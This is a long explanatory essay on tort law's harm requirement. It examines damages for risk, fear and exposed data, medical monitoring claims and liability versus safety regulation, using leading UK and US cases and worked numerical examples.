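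The appeal court broke up the two groups because the laws of many states applied and the tyres differed too much from one another, not because of the widget example, which appears in a footnote. Easterbrook wrote there that paying either $500 to every buyer or $50,000 to every injured buyer would create the right incentives. He objected only to doing both, so the footnote is not an argument for waiting.

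Adar and Perry reply that doubling the bill distorts behaviour under strict liability but not under negligence, if courts apply it correctly. A company can avoid the whole bill under negligence by taking reasonable care, so it has no reason to take more. The plant's owner would buy the $1 million valve whether skipping it meant an expected bill of $2.5 million or $5 million. They read Easterbrook's example as a strict liability case, though he described the defect as avoidable and cited Hand's barge case. If his manufacturer were liable only for negligence, their reply would apply to the widgets too.

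The weak point, as Adar and Perry acknowledge, is that courts make mistakes. Suppose the valve was the only possible precaution and cost $3 million. Skipping it would not be negligent, because it would prevent only $2.5 million of expected harm. If courts wrongly call this negligent, a company facing a single bill will still skip the valve, because $2.5 million is less than $3 million. A company facing a double bill of $5 million will buy it, which wastes $500,000. Adar and Perry say that nobody knows how common such mistakes are, and that courts also sometimes fail to find negligence where it exists.

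The $20 million figure also assumes that everyone who falls ill sues and collects. If only one in three does, the company pays $10 million for the risk and about $3.3 million for the illnesses. The overcharge is then much smaller, and the payment for risk makes up for the claims that nobody brings. The objection to paying twice is therefore strongest where ordinary liability already works well, which is also where the extra claim would do the least good.

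Another answer, which Adar and Perry suggest, is that anyone who sues over the risk should lose the right to sue again if the harm follows. If half the neighbours claim early, together they get $5 million. About 10 of the others will fall ill and collect another $5 million, so the company's expected bill stays at $10 million however many neighbours claim early.

This solves the problem of the company's incentives but leaves some sick people with very little. If all 1,000 claim early, $9.8 million goes to people who never fall ill, and the 20 who fall ill get $10,000 each towards losses of $500,000. They would be fully protected only if they could buy insurance against the disease for $10,000 and did so. Paying after harm provides that insurance automatically. Most people would prefer it, because losing $500,000 can ruin someone and going without $10,000 usually doesn't.

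Keeping both claims can also hurt the sick. If the company owns $12 million and pays $10 million for the risk, it has $2 million left for the 20 who fall ill, or $100,000 each. Adar and Perry accept that early claims could use up the money this way, and would address the problem by choosing other remedies, such as court orders.

### A thousand small claims or 20 large ones

Lawsuits cost money too. Suppose each neighbour's claim for risk costs $20,000 in lawyers', experts' and court time. A thousand claims would cost $20 million, twice the harm. Even if each claim for actual illness cost $100,000, the 20 claims would cost only $2 million.

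Adar and Perry expect far fewer claims for risk than these numbers suggest. Most people never learn that a passing driver was looking at a phone, and most who do won't sue. When many people know about the same danger, they can sue together, or one person can seek a court order that would protect everyone. Courts could also award each claimant the same modest sum.

Suing together works better when the claimants faced similar risks. The neighbours all breathed the same chemical in the same state at about the same time, whereas the Firestone tyres came in 67 specifications and owners had used them in different climates and on different roads. Easterbrook also warned that combining millions of claims raises the stakes so much that defendants will almost always settle, for an amount that reflects their fear of a ruinous verdict as well as the merits of the claims.

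*A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell 2012) offers a further argument for waiting. Suppose a restaurant can install sprinklers for $2,000, and they cut its long-term chance of a $100,000 fire from 4 per cent to 1 per cent. That prevents $3,000 of expected harm, so the restaurant should install them. Checking whether it has installed them costs $500.

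- If inspectors check every restaurant, enforcement costs $500 per restaurant.
- If they check 2 per cent of restaurants at random and fine offenders $100,000, the expected fine is $2,000, just enough to make restaurants comply. Enforcement then costs an average of $10 per restaurant.
- If a court checks only after a fire, enforcement costs an average of $5, because only 1 per cent of restaurants with sprinklers have one.

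The court needs so few checks because a restaurant that skips the sprinklers is four times as likely to have a fire and end up in court, whereas a random inspection is no more likely to reach an offender than anyone else. Shavell adds that courts can examine each case more closely because they examine fewer, which may explain why a trial about a fire covers many details that fire codes leave out.

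He compares negligence with regulation, not with damages for risk. But a court that heard claims for risk would also have to examine restaurants that never had a fire, so much of the saving would disappear. The example assumes that courts and inspectors never make mistakes, that a check costs the same before and after a fire, and that every restaurant can pay $100,000.

Courts would also find claims for risk harder to value. Suppose experts agree only that the chemical gives each neighbour between a 1 and a 4 per cent chance of the disease. The expected harm of operating without the valve is then between $1.25 million and $5 million. The whole range is above $1 million, so the company was negligent on any estimate. But the damages for risk after a leak could be anything from $5 million to $20 million. A court can decide whether there was a breach from a rough probability, but it needs a precise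 one to set an award for risk. If it waits, it can count the people who are ill instead of estimating how many will be.

Waiting introduces a different error, hindsight bias. People who know an accident happened tend to exaggerate how likely it was beforehand. A jury that has just heard from 20 sick people may decide the leak was predictable all along. So although waiting gives courts better evidence about the size of the harm, it may make them worse at judging whether the company was careless.

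### Liability or safety rules

If courts wait for harm, legislators can still act earlier by setting safety rules. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors that determine which approach is better:

- whether private parties or a public authority know more about the risk
- whether injurers could pay in full for the harm
- whether they might escape a lawsuit
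- how much each system costs to run

Liability works well when a company understands its own risks better than an official could. Regulation works better when the official knows more, when the company could not pay for the harm, or when victims could not work out whom to sue. Shavell concludes that liability should be the main control on activities that lead to typical torts, and that serious hazards to health or the environment need direct regulation. The leak looks more like one of those hazards, because the disease is slow to appear and may be hard to trace.

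In the Shavell model of 1983, a regulator cannot fit its standards to each company's risk because it knows less about that risk than the company does. Suppose a leak would cause $2 million of harm at one plant and $18 million at another, and the regulator cannot tell them apart. It sets a single standard suited to the average of $10 million, so the safer plant spends too much on precautions and the more dangerous one spends too little. Liability corrects for this because each company expects to pay for the harm its own plant would do. Using both regulation and liability is therefore usually best. The regulator can set a lower standard than it would without lawsuits, and the threat of liability will lead the more dangerous plants to exceed it. If lawsuits are too unlikely or companies own too little, however, no company will do more than the standard requires, and safety will depend entirely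 on regulation.

Economists disagree about whether a company that follows safety regulations should still be liable for harm. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that mistakes by courts make lawsuits unpredictable and discourage companies from starting useful activities. In some situations, they would exempt companies that comply with a safety standard from tort liability altogether, and in others they would only reduce the penalty. Shavell would keep companies liable, because regulators cannot afford to check everything that a court can examine after an accident. The answer probably depends on how much of the danger the standard covers. For example, compliance with a rule about valves is a poor reason to excuse a company for an accident in which its staff ignored an alarm.

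*Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, which the US National Academy of Engineering published in 1994, favours tort law for very unlikely events, since it may be cheaper than writing and enforcing rules. It favours regulation when companies are too poor to pay for the harm they cause.

Suppose a plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $50 billion disaster, and the company that owns it is worth $100 million. The expected harm to other people is $500,000, but the company can lose only $100 million. Its expected loss is therefore $1,000, so it would not spend $2,000 to remove the danger.

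## Testing whether the claimant has already been injured

A claimant who can't persuade a court to drop the harm requirement can try to show that she already meets it. She has to point to something the danger has already done to her, whether or not the disease or accident she fears ever comes. This is usually a change in her body that she can't feel, the fear itself, or the exposure of private information. Suppose doctors find traces of the leaked chemical in the blood of all 1,000 neighbours. Whether they have a claim depends on what the chemical has changed.

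### Changes in the body without symptoms

Asbestos can cause pleural plaques, which are patches of thickening on the membrane around the lungs. They very rarely cause symptoms, and they do not develop into anything worse. But people who have them also have asbestos fibres in their lungs, and the fibres may separately cause fatal diseases such as the cancer mesothelioma.

In *Rothwell v Chemical & Insulating Co* (2007), workers sued their employers over plaques caused by negligent exposure to asbestos. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, rejected all their claims. Lord Hoffmann described damage as "being worse off, physically or economically". He pointed out that a physical change alone is not enough, because a successful operation also changes the body. The plaques had changed the workers' lungs but had not left the workers worse off.

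The workers also argued that the plaques, the risk of disease and their anxiety about it together amounted to damage. The lawyers called this "aggregation theory", the New Law Journal reports. The argument failed because the risk and the anxiety came from the fibres, not from the plaques, and neither supports a negligence claim by itself. One of the workers, Mr Grieves, had developed clinical depression after his diagnosis, and psychiatric illness can count as damage. He still lost because, as Thompsons Solicitors' *House of Lords rejects pleural plaques claim* explains, the risk would not have caused a psychiatric illness in a person of reasonable fortitude.

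Eleven years later, three workers with no symptoms won their case in the UK Supreme Court, *Dryden and others v Johnson Matthey Plc* (2018). Their employer, which made catalytic converters, had failed to clean its factories properly, and contact with platinum salts caused the workers to develop an antibody. The antibody itself caused no symptoms, but further exposure to the salts would give most people in their position an allergy, with running eyes, skin irritation or breathing problems. When a routine skin test revealed the antibody, the company stopped them working near platinum. One took another job at the company, at what he said was much lower pay, and the other two were out of work.

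The trial judge and the Court of Appeal thought that *Rothwell* defeated the claim, because the antibody was harmless in itself and the lost wages were a purely financial loss. Lady Black, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, disagreed. She held that the company had impaired the workers' bodily capacity, because their bodies were no longer fit for work around platinum.

She relied partly on *Cartledge v E Jopling & Sons* (1963), in which steelworkers had breathed in silica dust that scarred their lungs. They noticed nothing in normal life, but the House of Lords held that they had suffered damage. The third column below shows how the three conditions differ.

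| Condition | Symptoms | Effect of the change itself | Damage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung scarring from silica (*Cartledge*) | None in normal life | Reduced lung capacity and shorter life expectancy | Yes |
| Pleural plaques (*Rothwell*) | None, with very rare exceptions | None | No |
| Platinum salt sensitisation (*Dryden*) | None without further contact | Loss of the capacity to work near platinum | Yes |

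A change in the body therefore counts as damage if *the change itself* leaves the person appreciably worse off in health or capability, even without symptoms. The claimant cannot rely on a danger that comes from something other than that change, even if the same exposure caused both.

Johnson Matthey objected that the workers were presenting a risk of allergy as an injury, and that an allergy would never develop now that they had stopped working with platinum. Lady Black answered that the workers had already lost something. She compared them to coffee tasters whose sense of taste is impaired too slightly for anyone else to notice. The company's barrister had also conceded that a person who became sensitive to sunlight would have an injury, and Lady Black saw no real difference between avoiding the sun and avoiding the workplace where one earns a living.

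Her reasoning is less clear about people who lose nothing in practice. She thought that a worker who became sensitised just before retirement would still be injured but would receive less money. If so, the injury must be the lost capacity itself, whether or not the person would have used it, which makes the claim wider than the coffee-taster example suggests.

Under this principle, the outcome also depends little on how much danger a person is in. The platinum workers won even though they could avoid allergic reactions completely, while the men with plaques received no compensation for a risk of fatal cancer that they could do nothing about. This is consistent with the harm requirement, but it will seem strange to anyone who thinks compensation should depend on the size of the threat.

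Harmless traces of the chemical in the neighbours' blood would, like plaques, not count as an injury. If the chemical had made a decorator react to ordinary paint, so that she had to give up her trade, she would have a good claim under *Dryden*. A damaged cell that is the first stage of the disease would be harder to classify. The plaque claims failed partly because plaques are not the first stage of any disease, which suggests that such a cell might count as an injury if doctors could find it.

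Finding that a claimant has already been injured can also defeat the claim. The steelworkers in *Cartledge* had sued late, so they argued that they were not injured until they learned of their disease. The judges held that the damage had occurred before the workers knew of it, and that the limitation period had already run out.

### Scotland's change to the rule

Parliaments can also decide what counts as an injury. Under the Scottish Parliament's *Damages (Asbestos-related Conditions) (Scotland) Act 2009*, pleural plaques caused by asbestos are "a personal injury which is not negligible", and people who have them can sue. The Act applies the same rule to asbestosis and thickening of the lining of the lungs, even when they cause no impairment. It treats this as always having been the law, except for claims already settled or decided. The time limit for suing also does not count the period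 from 17 October 2007, the date of *Rothwell*, until the Act took effect.

Insurance companies, which would have to pay many of these claims, challenged the Act in *AXA General Insurance Limited and others v The Lord Advocate and others* (2011). The UK Supreme Court rejected their argument that the Act breached their human rights, according to the New Law Journal's *Ruling ends legal limbo* (2011). A retired shipbuilder with plaques can therefore sue in Glasgow but not in London. Northern Ireland passed a similar law in 2011.

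The Scottish Act leaves the general test in place, so a Scottish worker with some other harmless change in his body would gain nothing from it. But the Act does show that what counts as "injury" is partly a choice about who should bear a cost. Legislators can change what counts for one substance without deciding whether risk in general is a harm.

### Fear

Fear is real, and most people would pay to avoid years of it. American courts have set different thresholds for claiming damages for fear, even in cases with similar facts.

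Michael Buckley was a pipefitter at Grand Central Terminal in New York in the late 1980s, where he was exposed to asbestos dust from pipe insulation. Business Insurance's *Supreme Court Asbestos Exposure Case May Increase Liability Risks* (1997) calls the workers exposed there "snowmen". After a class on the dangers of asbestos, Buckley began to fear cancer, with some cause, though checkups had found no disease. He sued the railroad under the Federal Employers' Liability Act, which lets railroad workers recover for an injury caused by their employer's negligence.

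An earlier decision under that Act had allowed damages for distress if the worker suffered a "physical impact" or was in immediate danger of physical harm. Buckley argued that the dust had touched him, and an appeal court agreed. The US Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Metro-North Commuter Railroad Co. v. Buckley* (1997), holding that contact with a substance that might cause a disease much later is not such an impact. The cases behind the rule involved accidents that hurt someone at once or nearly did. Buckley could recover for his distress only if he developed symptoms.

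The Court noted that other courts had nearly always refused such claims from people without a disease or symptoms. It also relied on general policy concerns about claims for distress, including the difficulty of separating serious claims from trivial ones and the danger of unlimited liability. Buckley argued that his exposure and his higher risk of death proved his fear was genuine just as well as a symptom would. That seems right, since a symptom such as a cough doesn't show how frightened someone is. But a great many people could prove exposure, so the concern about unlimited liability remains. The Court also refused him a lump sum for future checkups.

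Six years later, in *Norfolk & Western Railway Co. v. Ayers et al* (2003), the US Supreme Court reached a different result on fear of the same disease from the same substance. Six former railroad workers had asbestosis, a noncancerous scarring of the lungs. None had cancer, but they feared developing it. The Court held, by five votes to four, that they could recover for that fear as part of the pain and suffering of asbestosis if each proved his fear was "genuine and serious". Justice Ginsburg compared a worker in their position to a man with a sword hanging over him, who does not know whether or when it will fall. The Court upheld the jury's award of $4.9 million.

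The US Department of Justice, in its brief to the Court, *Norfolk v. Ayers*, had argued that workers could recover for distress that came with their asbestosis but not for the mere fear of a separate disease. The argument has some merit. Asbestos fibres created the risk of cancer for both these workers and Buckley, so the scarring in the workers' lungs did not make their fear any more reasonable than his. The scarring did give them an existing claim to which they could add the fear, which the plaques did not give the English workers.

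The "genuine and serious" requirement has had some effect. In 2009 the Court overturned a $5 million award to an electrician with asbestosis because the trial judge should have told the jury about the requirement, as Courthouse News reported in *High Court Overturns $5M Award to Worker*.

California takes another approach. *Potter v. Firestone Tire & Rubber Co* (1993), a Supreme Court of California case, involved two couples who lived beside a landfill near Salinas. Waste from a Firestone tyre factory had contaminated their well water with carcinogens. None of the four had cancer or any sign of it, and nobody had quantified their increased risk. The lower courts had awarded them about $4 million for their distress.

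The majority held that someone exposed through ordinary negligence can recover for fear of cancer without a physical injury, but only if the cancer is more likely than not to develop. Because everyone is exposed to some carcinogens in daily life, the majority worried that a lower threshold would allow an enormous number of claims and could use up money needed by people who later fell ill. But claimants do not have to show that cancer is likely if their fear is reasonable and the polluter acted with "a willful and conscious disregard of safety" (Los Angeles Times, 1993).

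In an article on the case in the law journal *Environs*, Newell argues that this threshold confuses fear of cancer with an increased risk of cancer. The criticism is strong, because a person with a 30 per cent chance of a fatal disease has excellent reason to be afraid, yet under the majority's rule she recovers nothing unless the polluter behaved outrageously. The rule makes more sense as a way of limiting the number of claims. Justice George, one of three California Supreme Court judges who wrote separately, would have let the couples recover even if Firestone had only been negligent.

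The neighbours' 2 per cent risk is far below California's threshold, so they would have to rely on the exception and show that the plant's owner consciously disregarded their safety when he refused to buy the valve. Under the two railroad cases, a neighbour with chemical scarring in her lungs could claim for her fear of the disease, but her husband, with the same risk and the same fear, could not if his lungs were healthy.

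### Exposed information

Some claimants have lost control of their personal information and fear that strangers will misuse it. In US federal court, they must first show the concrete injury required for standing, and *TransUnion v. Ramirez* is the main authority on when a risk of future harm meets that requirement.

TransUnion put an alert on people's credit files if their names matched any on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The matching was crude, so the company also flagged law-abiding people who shared a name with someone on the list. Sergio Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people under a federal statute that requires credit reporters to take care over accuracy. According to the National Review, a jury awarded the group more than $60 million, and an appeals court cut this to about $40 million, or nearly $5,000 each.

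The Supreme Court divided the group by whether TransUnion had given a person's information to third parties. Jones Day's *Supreme Court Narrows Article III Standing in Damages Actions* (2021) explains that TransUnion had done so for only 1,853 people.

| Group | People | Share of the total | Could claim damages for the inaccurate files? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third parties received the file | 1,853 | 23% | Yes |
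| No evidence that third parties received it | 6,332 | 77% | No |

Justice Kavanaugh, writing for a five-to-four majority, compared the first group's injury to defamation, the tort of damaging someone's reputation by telling others something false. He compared the second group's files to an insulting letter that its author leaves in a desk drawer. The company had been equally careless with every file. Inside Class Actions' *Supreme Court Confirms That Every Class Member Must Have Article III Standing* (2021) explains that each member of a group lawsuit must have standing to recover damages, so a lead claimant's real injury does not entitle thousands of uninjured members to recover.

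The 6,332 claimants argued that they had faced a risk that TransUnion would send out their files. Kavanaugh replied that claimants need standing separately for each remedy they want, so a serious and imminent risk may be enough for an injunction but not for damages. An injunction can prevent harm, and a court that waits for proof of harm may be too late to prevent it. Damages compensate for harm that has already happened, and by the time of judgment a court can often check whether it has. TransUnion had not sent the files out during the period in question, so there was no harm from disclosure to compensate. The majority left open whether distress at knowing about a risk could be enough, since most of the group had not shown that they knew.

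This reasoning is persuasive when the danger has passed, but less so for the neighbours, who may not know for 20 years whether the leak has made them ill. An injunction, which Kavanaugh's distinction leaves open, would come too late to help them.

Data breaches test this distinction most often, because hackers may hold stolen information for years before using it. In *Holmes v. Elephant Insurance* (2025), hackers had taken driver's licence numbers from an insurer. The federal appeal court for Virginia and neighbouring states held that only claimants whose numbers had appeared on the dark web, where criminals trade stolen data, had standing to seek damages. The court drew much the same line as in *TransUnion*, with publication to criminals in place of a report to a lender.

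Other federal appeal courts have required less. In *Bohnak v. Marsh & McLennan* (2023), the federal appeal court in New York allowed a former employee to sue after hackers accessed her name and Social Security number, though she had no evidence that anyone had misused them. At the start of 2026, the federal courts still had no common rule. Even a claimant with standing may lose if state negligence law does not recognise her loss as harm.

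English data protection law is more generous, because it rests on a statute that allows compensation for distress. In *Farley v Paymaster* (2025), a pensions administrator had posted police officers' benefit statements to out-of-date addresses. A High Court judge dismissed most of the claims because the officers could not show that anyone had opened the envelopes. The Court of Appeal revived them, holding that an officer can recover for a well-founded fear that someone will misuse the information. English claimants may therefore recover damages even when nobody has read their information, although that fact defeated the damages claim in *TransUnion*.

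### Questions to ask of a new claim

Anyone assessing a claim that a threat has already caused an injury can work through these questions in order:

1. **Has anything changed apart from the odds?** If the claimant can point only to a higher probability of harm, the claim will usually fail at once, as Patricia Lowe's did against the tobacco companies.
2. **Does the change itself make the claimant worse off?** Many claims fail here because the change only proves exposure. The claimant needs to show a loss of health or capability, or find a statute like Scotland's.
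3. **If the claim is for fear, is there a recognised injury to attach it to?** Without one, the claimant must meet the local threshold for fear alone, which may mean symptoms or a better than even chance of disease. Genuine fear often falls short of both.
4. **If the claim is about information, has anyone else received it?** Claims for damages in US federal courts often fail because the data may have gone no further, and every member of a group must pass this test.
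5. **When did the injury happen?** A claimant who proves an early, hidden injury may also prove that she sued too late.
6. **What does the claimant want the court to do?** A danger that is serious and close may justify an injunction even when the answers to the earlier questions rule out damages.

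## Claiming the cost of tests, repairs and other precautions

Patricia Lowe lost her case against the tobacco companies partly because Oregon's judges treated the cost of CT scans as a purely financial loss. Judges in some other states have accepted her argument. They reason that a court does not have to decide whether a risk is a harm, because the defendant's conduct has made the tests necessary now, even if the disease never comes.

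*Friends for All Children v. Lockheed* (1984) was the first American decision to allow a claim for the cost of medical tests without proof of injury. The claimants were children who had survived a plane crash during the evacuation of Vietnamese orphans in 1975 and might have suffered brain damage. The federal appeal court in Washington gave the best-known illustration of such a claim. A motorcyclist runs a red light and knocks down a pedestrian, who lands on his head. Doctors recommend expensive tests, which find no injury. Few people would say that the pedestrian should pay for the tests himself.

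The New Hampshire Supreme Court rejected this reasoning in *Brown v. Saint-Gobain* (2023). It held that neither an increased risk nor the present medical costs arising from it count as an injury, according to Inside Class Actions' *New Hampshire Supreme Court Rejects Medical Monitoring Claims* (2023). There is some logic in this, since people could otherwise turn any risk into a loss by spending money on it, but the pedestrian didn't invent his loss. Courts that allow claims for medical monitoring, the regular testing of people exposed to a danger, guard against invented losses by asking whether the tests are medically necessary.

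### The wells in Jackson Township

The leading case is *Ayers v. Township of Jackson*, which the New Jersey Supreme Court decided in 1987 (it is unrelated to the railroad case *Norfolk v. Ayers*). Toxic chemicals from a landfill run by the township seeped into the groundwater that fed nearby wells. Residents had to stop drinking the water and had no running supply for about 20 months. 339 residents sued the township, but none sought damages for a particular illness.

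| Item | Jury's award | New Jersey Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|
| Future medical tests | $8.2 million | Allowed |
| Life without running water | $5.4 million | Allowed |
| Emotional distress | $2.1 million | Refused, under a statute protecting public bodies |
| Increased risk of disease | None, because the trial judge had dismissed the claim | Refused |

The award for tests came to about $24,000 a person. The judges upheld it but awarded nothing for the risk that made the tests necessary, because the two claims required different proof. The residents' expert could not say how much their risk of disease had risen, so any sum for that risk would have been a guess, and the judges were unwilling to impose liability on a public body on that basis. The claim for tests did not depend on that figure, because a doctor can recommend a yearly examination for someone who drank carcinogens without knowing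 whether the added chance of cancer is 1 per cent or 4 per cent. A court can also find out what an examination costs.

The residents still needed expert evidence on how much they had drunk, how toxic the chemicals were, how serious the possible diseases were, how far the exposure had raised the risk, and whether early diagnosis would help. A resident who took money for tests and then fell ill could bring a separate claim for the illness, which was the judges' answer to the timing problem that would puzzle Justice Walters in Oregon 21 years later.

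New Jersey has since limited the decision. In 2008 the same court refused medical monitoring to people who had taken the painkiller Vioxx, because the state's product liability statute did not count monitoring as "harm" without an injury, as Schwartz and Appel explain.

### What the claimant must prove

In *Donovan v. Philip Morris USA* (2009), Massachusetts smokers asked for the same kind of scans as Lowe, from one of the same companies. The state's highest court allowed the claim. Bloomberg Law's *A Growing Number of States Recognize Medical Monitoring Claims* reports its view that tort law had to adapt to exposures whose full effects appear only later. The claimant has to show that:

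1. the defendant was negligent
2. the negligence caused the claimant's exposure to a hazardous substance
3. the substance produced at least "subcellular changes" that substantially increased the risk of a serious disease
4. an effective test can detect the disease early
5. early detection and prompt treatment would significantly reduce the risk of death or the severity of the disease
6. good medical practice calls for the tests at regular intervals
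7. the tests have a cost, which the claimant can put in present-day money.

The third requirement is a much weaker version of the harm requirement that English judges applied when they rejected claims by men with visible plaques around their lungs. Most states that allow monitoring claims don't impose this third requirement.

Under the fifth requirement, someone exposed to a chemical that causes an untreatable cancer has a weaker claim than someone whose likely disease is curable, even though she has more to fear. This is because finding the cancer early would do her no good. The result makes sense if the money is meant to prevent harm, but very little sense if it is meant to compensate people for danger. West Virginia's highest court does not require a treatment to exist.

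### A lump sum or a fund

A jury that awards $24,000 for future tests cannot make the claimant take them. Schwartz and Appel cite cases in which claimants spent the money on other things, and quote a commentary predicting that most healthy people would prefer "a new home, car or vacation". The judges in *Ayers* let the lump sums stand but recommended a fund for later mass claims against public bodies. The defendant pays into a court-supervised account that covers tests as people have them, so it saves the money for any tests that claimants skip. A fund also fits Goldberg and Zipursky's view of monitoring as a court order made before any tort is complete.

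A court that ordered a monitoring programme, however, would have to decide who qualifies, which tests to offer and how often, how long the programme should last, and what happens to unspent money. It would also have to consider whether false alarms and the risks of the tests outweigh the benefit. Michigan's Supreme Court, refusing a programme for people exposed to dioxin, said that judges had neither the scientific expertise nor the staff to run one. Monitoring can also be expensive. In 2010 West Virginia's highest court upheld a $130 million monitoring award to about 8,500 people, or roughly $15,300 each.

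### Two neighbouring states

Residents near Saint-Gobain factories in Vermont and New Hampshire sued over PFOA, an industrial chemical. In *Sullivan v. Saint-Gobain* (2019), a federal judge applying Vermont law allowed a medical monitoring claim to proceed, writing that judges should not apply the physical injury rule without asking what it is for. Vermont's legislature later created a statutory right to monitoring. The New Hampshire residents' monitoring claim failed in *Brown*.

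In the most recent of these decisions, *Smith* (2025), the Colorado Court of Appeals rejected a claim for monitoring costs without injury, as the law firm Dechert (2025) reports. Federal judges had been predicting since 1991 that Colorado's Supreme Court would probably allow such claims, so relying on a federal court's forecast of state law is risky for a claimant.

Lawyers disagree about how many states allow monitoring claims without physical injury. The American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatements, lists 16 states and the District of Columbia as at least appearing to allow them, and 19 states as rejecting or appearing to reject them. Two of its members who opposed the new rule counted 14 jurisdictions in favour and 28 against. Part of the gap comes from Massachusetts, Minnesota and New York, which the Institute lists as allowing claims if the claimant has a cellular or similar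 change, and the two members list as rejecting them. On both counts, more states reject these claims than allow them. Schwartz and Appel add that all three state supreme courts that decided the question between 2020 and early 2024 rejected them.

### The Restatement's rule

The Institute has nevertheless adopted a rule in favour. Its 2023 draft made a defendant liable for monitoring expenses "even absent manifestation of present bodily harm" on five conditions:

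1. The defendant exposed one or more people to "a significantly increased risk of serious future bodily harm".
2. It did so tortiously, the conduct caused the need for monitoring, and the monitoring falls within the scope of its liability.
3. Monitoring exists that makes faster detection and treatment "both possible and beneficial".
4. The monitoring differs from what doctors would normally recommend without the exposure.
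5. It is reasonably necessary, by accepted medical practice, to prevent or mitigate the harm.

Unlike the Massachusetts test, this one requires neither a subcellular change nor a toxic substance. The drafters gave the example of a chemical that raises a person's risk of cancer from 0.8 per cent to 2 per cent, which they considered well above the threshold. The neighbours of the leaking plant, who each face an extra 2 per cent risk, would easily meet it.

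Members of the American Law Institute ran out of time to vote on the rule in 2023, but they rejected four amendments, including one that would have required a present physical injury. The Institute's *Special Instructions* barred anyone from proposing those amendments again in 2024. At that year's meeting, another motion to replace the rule failed and members approved a revised draft, according to the Institute's *Daily Update* (2024). The revised text refers to a significantly increased risk of "a particular serious future bodily harm", so a claimant has to name the disease she fears.

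American Law Institute members approved the whole volume on 19 May 2025. *Torts* (2025), the institute's announcement of the vote, says the approved drafts are its official position, and lawyers may cite them as such, until it publishes the final text. A lawyer should therefore quote the 2024 draft, or the final text once it is published, not the 2023 wording. Neither the draft nor the final text binds a state's courts until its judges adopt it.

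### Would monitoring take money from the sick?

Schwartz and Appel argue that the rule does not match the law of any state. It most resembles the law of Florida, Pennsylvania and West Virginia, but all three require exposure to a proven hazardous substance. They also worry about how many people could bring claims. About 73 million Americans live within three miles of a site on the federal list of the most polluted places, and asbestos claims alone have bankrupted more than 140 companies. A company that pays to test healthy people may have too little money left to compensate others who fall ill.

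The Institute's commentary would let a court refuse to award monitoring costs when a defendant has endangered a vast number of people and can show that its liability would be practically unlimited, or that paying would put later compensation for the sick at serious risk. Schwartz and Appel object that this would give a company a better chance of escaping liability the more people it endangered. The criticism is fair, but their own preferred rule would excuse the company regardless of how many people it endangered.

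In *The Equity of Tort Claims for Medical Monitoring*, Geistfeld (2024) responds to the worry that paying for monitoring leaves less money for the sick. He accepts that courts have good reason to put bodily injury ahead of financial loss, because most defendants could not pay for every kind of loss that follows an accident. But monitoring is an unusual financial loss because it is meant to prevent or lessen bodily injury. Money does not really make up for cancer, so he argues that a legal system that pays people only once they have it treats future patients worse than present ones. He would limit each monitoring award to what a sick person could recover from a bankrupt defendant, and deduct anything the claimant's health insurer pays. The cap would have mattered in *Buckley*, where the worker asked for $950 a year for 36 years, or $34,200, while the average asbestos settlement was about $12,500.

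Another of his arguments works even if bodily and financial losses matter equally. Tort law already expects injured people to take reasonable steps to limit their losses and makes the defendant pay for those steps. If monitoring is a reasonable expense, it should reduce the defendant's total bill, because the tests cost less than the illness they prevent.

In the leak example, suppose monitoring costs $300 a year for each of the 1,000 neighbours and lasts 20 years. Ignoring interest, that is $6,000 a person and $6 million in all, compared with expected harm of $10,000 a person and $10 million in all. The tests can't prevent all of that harm, so they are worth buying only if early treatment would reduce the $500,000 cost of each of the 20 cases by more than $300,000 on average.

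| Cost of each case with early treatment | 20 cases | Monitoring | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 (no benefit) | $10 million | $6 million | $16 million |
| $400,000 | $8 million | $6 million | $14 million |
| $200,000 | $4 million | $6 million | $10 million |
| $100,000 | $2 million | $6 million | $8 million |

Monitoring is worth its cost only if early treatment saves more than $300,000 a case. Geistfeld's argument therefore depends on a court applying the medical conditions strictly. A court that required only that the tests be "beneficial" could approve the monitoring in the second row, where the company spends $6 million to save $2 million.

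The figures also give Schwartz and Appel some support. If the company owns $12 million and the tests do no good, it has $6 million left for the 20 people who fall ill, so each gets $300,000 instead of $500,000.

Having to pay for monitoring can still improve the company's incentives before the leak. When only a third of the sick could trace their disease to the plant, the $200,000 seal was cheaper for the company than the $1 million valve. If the company also expects to pay $6 million for monitoring after any leak, the seal and its expected damages come to about $1.13 million, so the valve is cheaper.

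The number of people who would sue is harder to estimate. Geistfeld writes that the states that allow monitoring claims "have not opened the floodgates", but gives no counts. Schwartz and Appel point to Louisiana, where claims followed a 1998 decision so quickly that the legislature reversed it, and to thousands of claimants in West Virginia. They also note that West Virginia's cases became less attractive after its highest court ruled out punitive damages, which suggests that the number of claims depends a good deal on what a claimant can win.

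### Dangerous buildings and products

The owner of a building with unsafe walls is in much the same position as the neighbours, since nobody has been hurt but making the building safe costs money. American courts usually refuse tort claims for the cost of repairing a defective product that has injured no one and damaged nothing else. They expect the buyer to rely on contract law, because the buyer and seller could have agreed in advance who would pay.

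Asbestos is the main exception. In *80 South Eighth Street v. Carey-Canada* (1992), the owner of a Minneapolis building sought the cost of removing and replacing asbestos fireproofing. The Minnesota Supreme Court allowed the claim because the owner wanted to protect the people who used the building, and was not complaining that the fireproofing worked badly. According to Geistfeld, the exception exists because buyers couldn't bargain over a cancer risk that the manufacturers had not disclosed. He thinks the same is true of someone who buys a drug with a hidden danger and later needs monitoring.

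Maryland's highest court goes further. In 1986 it let the owners of a condominium tower sue over shafts that lacked proper fire protection, and in 2007 it let car owners sue General Motors over seats that could collapse in a collision, although none of the claimants had been injured. To decide whether an uninjured claimant can sue, the court weighs the seriousness of the threatened injury against its probability, and accepts a lower probability if many people could die. Learned Hand multiplied the same two quantities to decide whether a defendant had been careless.

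In the English case *Murphy v Brentwood District Council* (1991), the House of Lords refused to allow a negligence claim for the cost of repairing a dangerous defect in a house. It reasoned that an owner who discovers the defect can avoid being hurt by repairing the house or leaving it, so his loss is only financial. Statutes give some home owners a claim instead, and separate statutes deal with the cost of cleaning up polluted land.

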